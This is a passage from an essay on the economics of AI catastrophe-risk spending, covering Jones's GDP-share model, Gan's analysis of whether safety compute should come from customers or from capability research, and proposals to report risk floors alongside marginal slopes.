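Jones also ran the model 10 million times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The starting risk, for example, could be anywhere from 0 to 2%, and the removable share anywhere from none to all of it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

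These results give no weight to future generations except where stated. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks.

The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, since nobody has measured how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones reflects this uncertainty by allowing almost any value, but the average then depends on treating all of them as equally likely. The baseline also implies spending over $13,000 per American each year, and I doubt safety researchers could use that much money well at first. According to Gilson (2026), Jones has said that he can't give the exact number. I think the model is good evidence that spending a very small share of GDP needs a justification, but poor evidence for any particular share.

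### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a company should take extra computing power for safety research from customers or from research that makes models more capable. He uses the risk model and full-speed scenario from his work on loss of control, with a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months.

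A regulator caps the service customers can lose. In the main case, the cap is 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during those 18 months, or about two months' worth. Gan's formal solution is a version of the marginal rule. Where nothing restricts the choice, the next unit of compute should be worth the same in capability research, safety research and customer service.

Taking safety compute from capability research rather than from customers has an extra safety benefit. It slows progress, so researchers learn more before each dangerous stage, although people also spend longer exposed to existing models. In the main case, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than one taken from customers.

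But delay also harms customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free once capability research is finished. If customers could use all of that freed compute, taking compute from them would reduce the hazard by 0.084 per unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research, so it should come from customers. If they could use none of it, the figure for capability research would rise to 0.111, so the compute should come from research. The answer changes when customers' share of compute after completion is 63.5%.

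At this budget, when the laboratory does safety work matters more than where it gets the compute. If it raises the safety share from 5% to a constant 14.8% by taking compute from customers, the risk falls from 75% to about 58%. If it instead starts with over a third of its compute in safety and gradually lowers the share, the risk falls to 51% with the same loss of service. Early safety work protects against nearly all the later danger, and customers lose less from it because compute is still scarce and the models are weaker. If the laboratory can also cut capability research, the risk falls by less than one additional percentage point.

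A starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. Because Gan again scales the assumed effect of safety research to match, cumulative hazard falls by about 49% in both cases.

The case for taking compute from capability research is stronger at larger budgets, because customers have fewer services left and each further cut hurts them more. When customers can lose up to 69.1% of services, the best plan that cuts only customer services leaves a 30% risk, while a plan that also cuts research leaves 21%, even if customers could use all the freed compute.

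The answer also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. Gan assumes 50%, but above about 64%, slowing the research is the cheaper choice even at the smaller budget, whatever customers can use later. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers, a rate Gan assumed rather than measured.

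### What a yes-or-no judgment does better

Gan's best plan for customer-funded safety still leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. The marginal rule shows how best to divide a budget, but not whether the project should go ahead. People who call a risk inherent are often trying to answer that second question.

Suppose A and B come from two different AI systems. Either disaster would cost $100 billion, and each system would bring $1.5 billion of benefits. For B, the developer should spend about $711 million. That leaves a risk of 0.14%, or $144 million of expected harm, so the total cost is about $856 million and the system is worth deploying. For A, the 2% floor means at least $2 billion of expected harm however much the developer spends, so the developer should not deploy that system. Ranking the two by initial slope would put A first, because its slope is steeper, and would not show that its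 system should be given up.

Jones's model has the same gap, because it assumes AI is coming anyway. When he raises the floor from 0.5% to 0.8%, the optimal spending on safety research falls from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9%. Spending less makes sense under that assumption, but a government that could still prevent AI should also see a higher floor as a reason to consider preventing it.

In an earlier paper, Jones posed a yes-or-no choice about whether to use AI that would raise growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. He found that people could reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also made them live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety. It also allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

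Ranking by slope also favours work whose results are easy to measure. Chen and colleagues could measure how cheaply their agents reduced deception in a small model, but nobody can measure how much an international agreement would reduce the chance of a takeover. A funder who treats an unknown slope as zero will never fund the agreement. Cotton-Barratt's model partly fixes this by giving unmeasured work a rough positive value.

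Spending a little can even have the opposite effect from spending a lot. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers who divide their compute between performance and safety. If better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A funder who measured only the effect of a small subsidy would give up on a policy that works in the model at a larger scale.

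### Reporting floors and slopes together

Most of these objections are to using the slope alone. A developer can report the estimated floor beside it, and a regulator can set a maximum tolerable risk, as British safety law does for workplaces. The regulator would refuse any system whose floor is above the limit. The developer would bring the risk of its other systems below the limit, then use the marginal rule to divide the rest of its budget.

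With a 5% limit on each system's risk, A needs about $26 million and B needs $200 million, as in the first section. With a budget below $226 million, the developer can't run both systems and must redesign or postpone one. Between $226 million and $252 million, the developer has to spend more on B than it would under the marginal rule. Above $252 million, following the marginal rule already brings both risks below 5%, so the limit changes nothing.

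If A's floor were 0.02% instead of 2%, it would account for only $20 million of expected harm in the earlier example. The system would then be well worth deploying, even though its risk would still be inherent.

A defender of the binary could reply that nobody knows the floor that precisely. In the last section's example, three measurements were consistent with a floor anywhere from zero to nearly 4%. For a $100 billion disaster, the unavoidable harm could therefore be anywhere from nothing to almost $4 billion. Where the harm is irreversible, the regulator could compare the limit with the top of that range and leave the developer to prove that the floor is lower. The developer would then have a reason to pay for the measurements.
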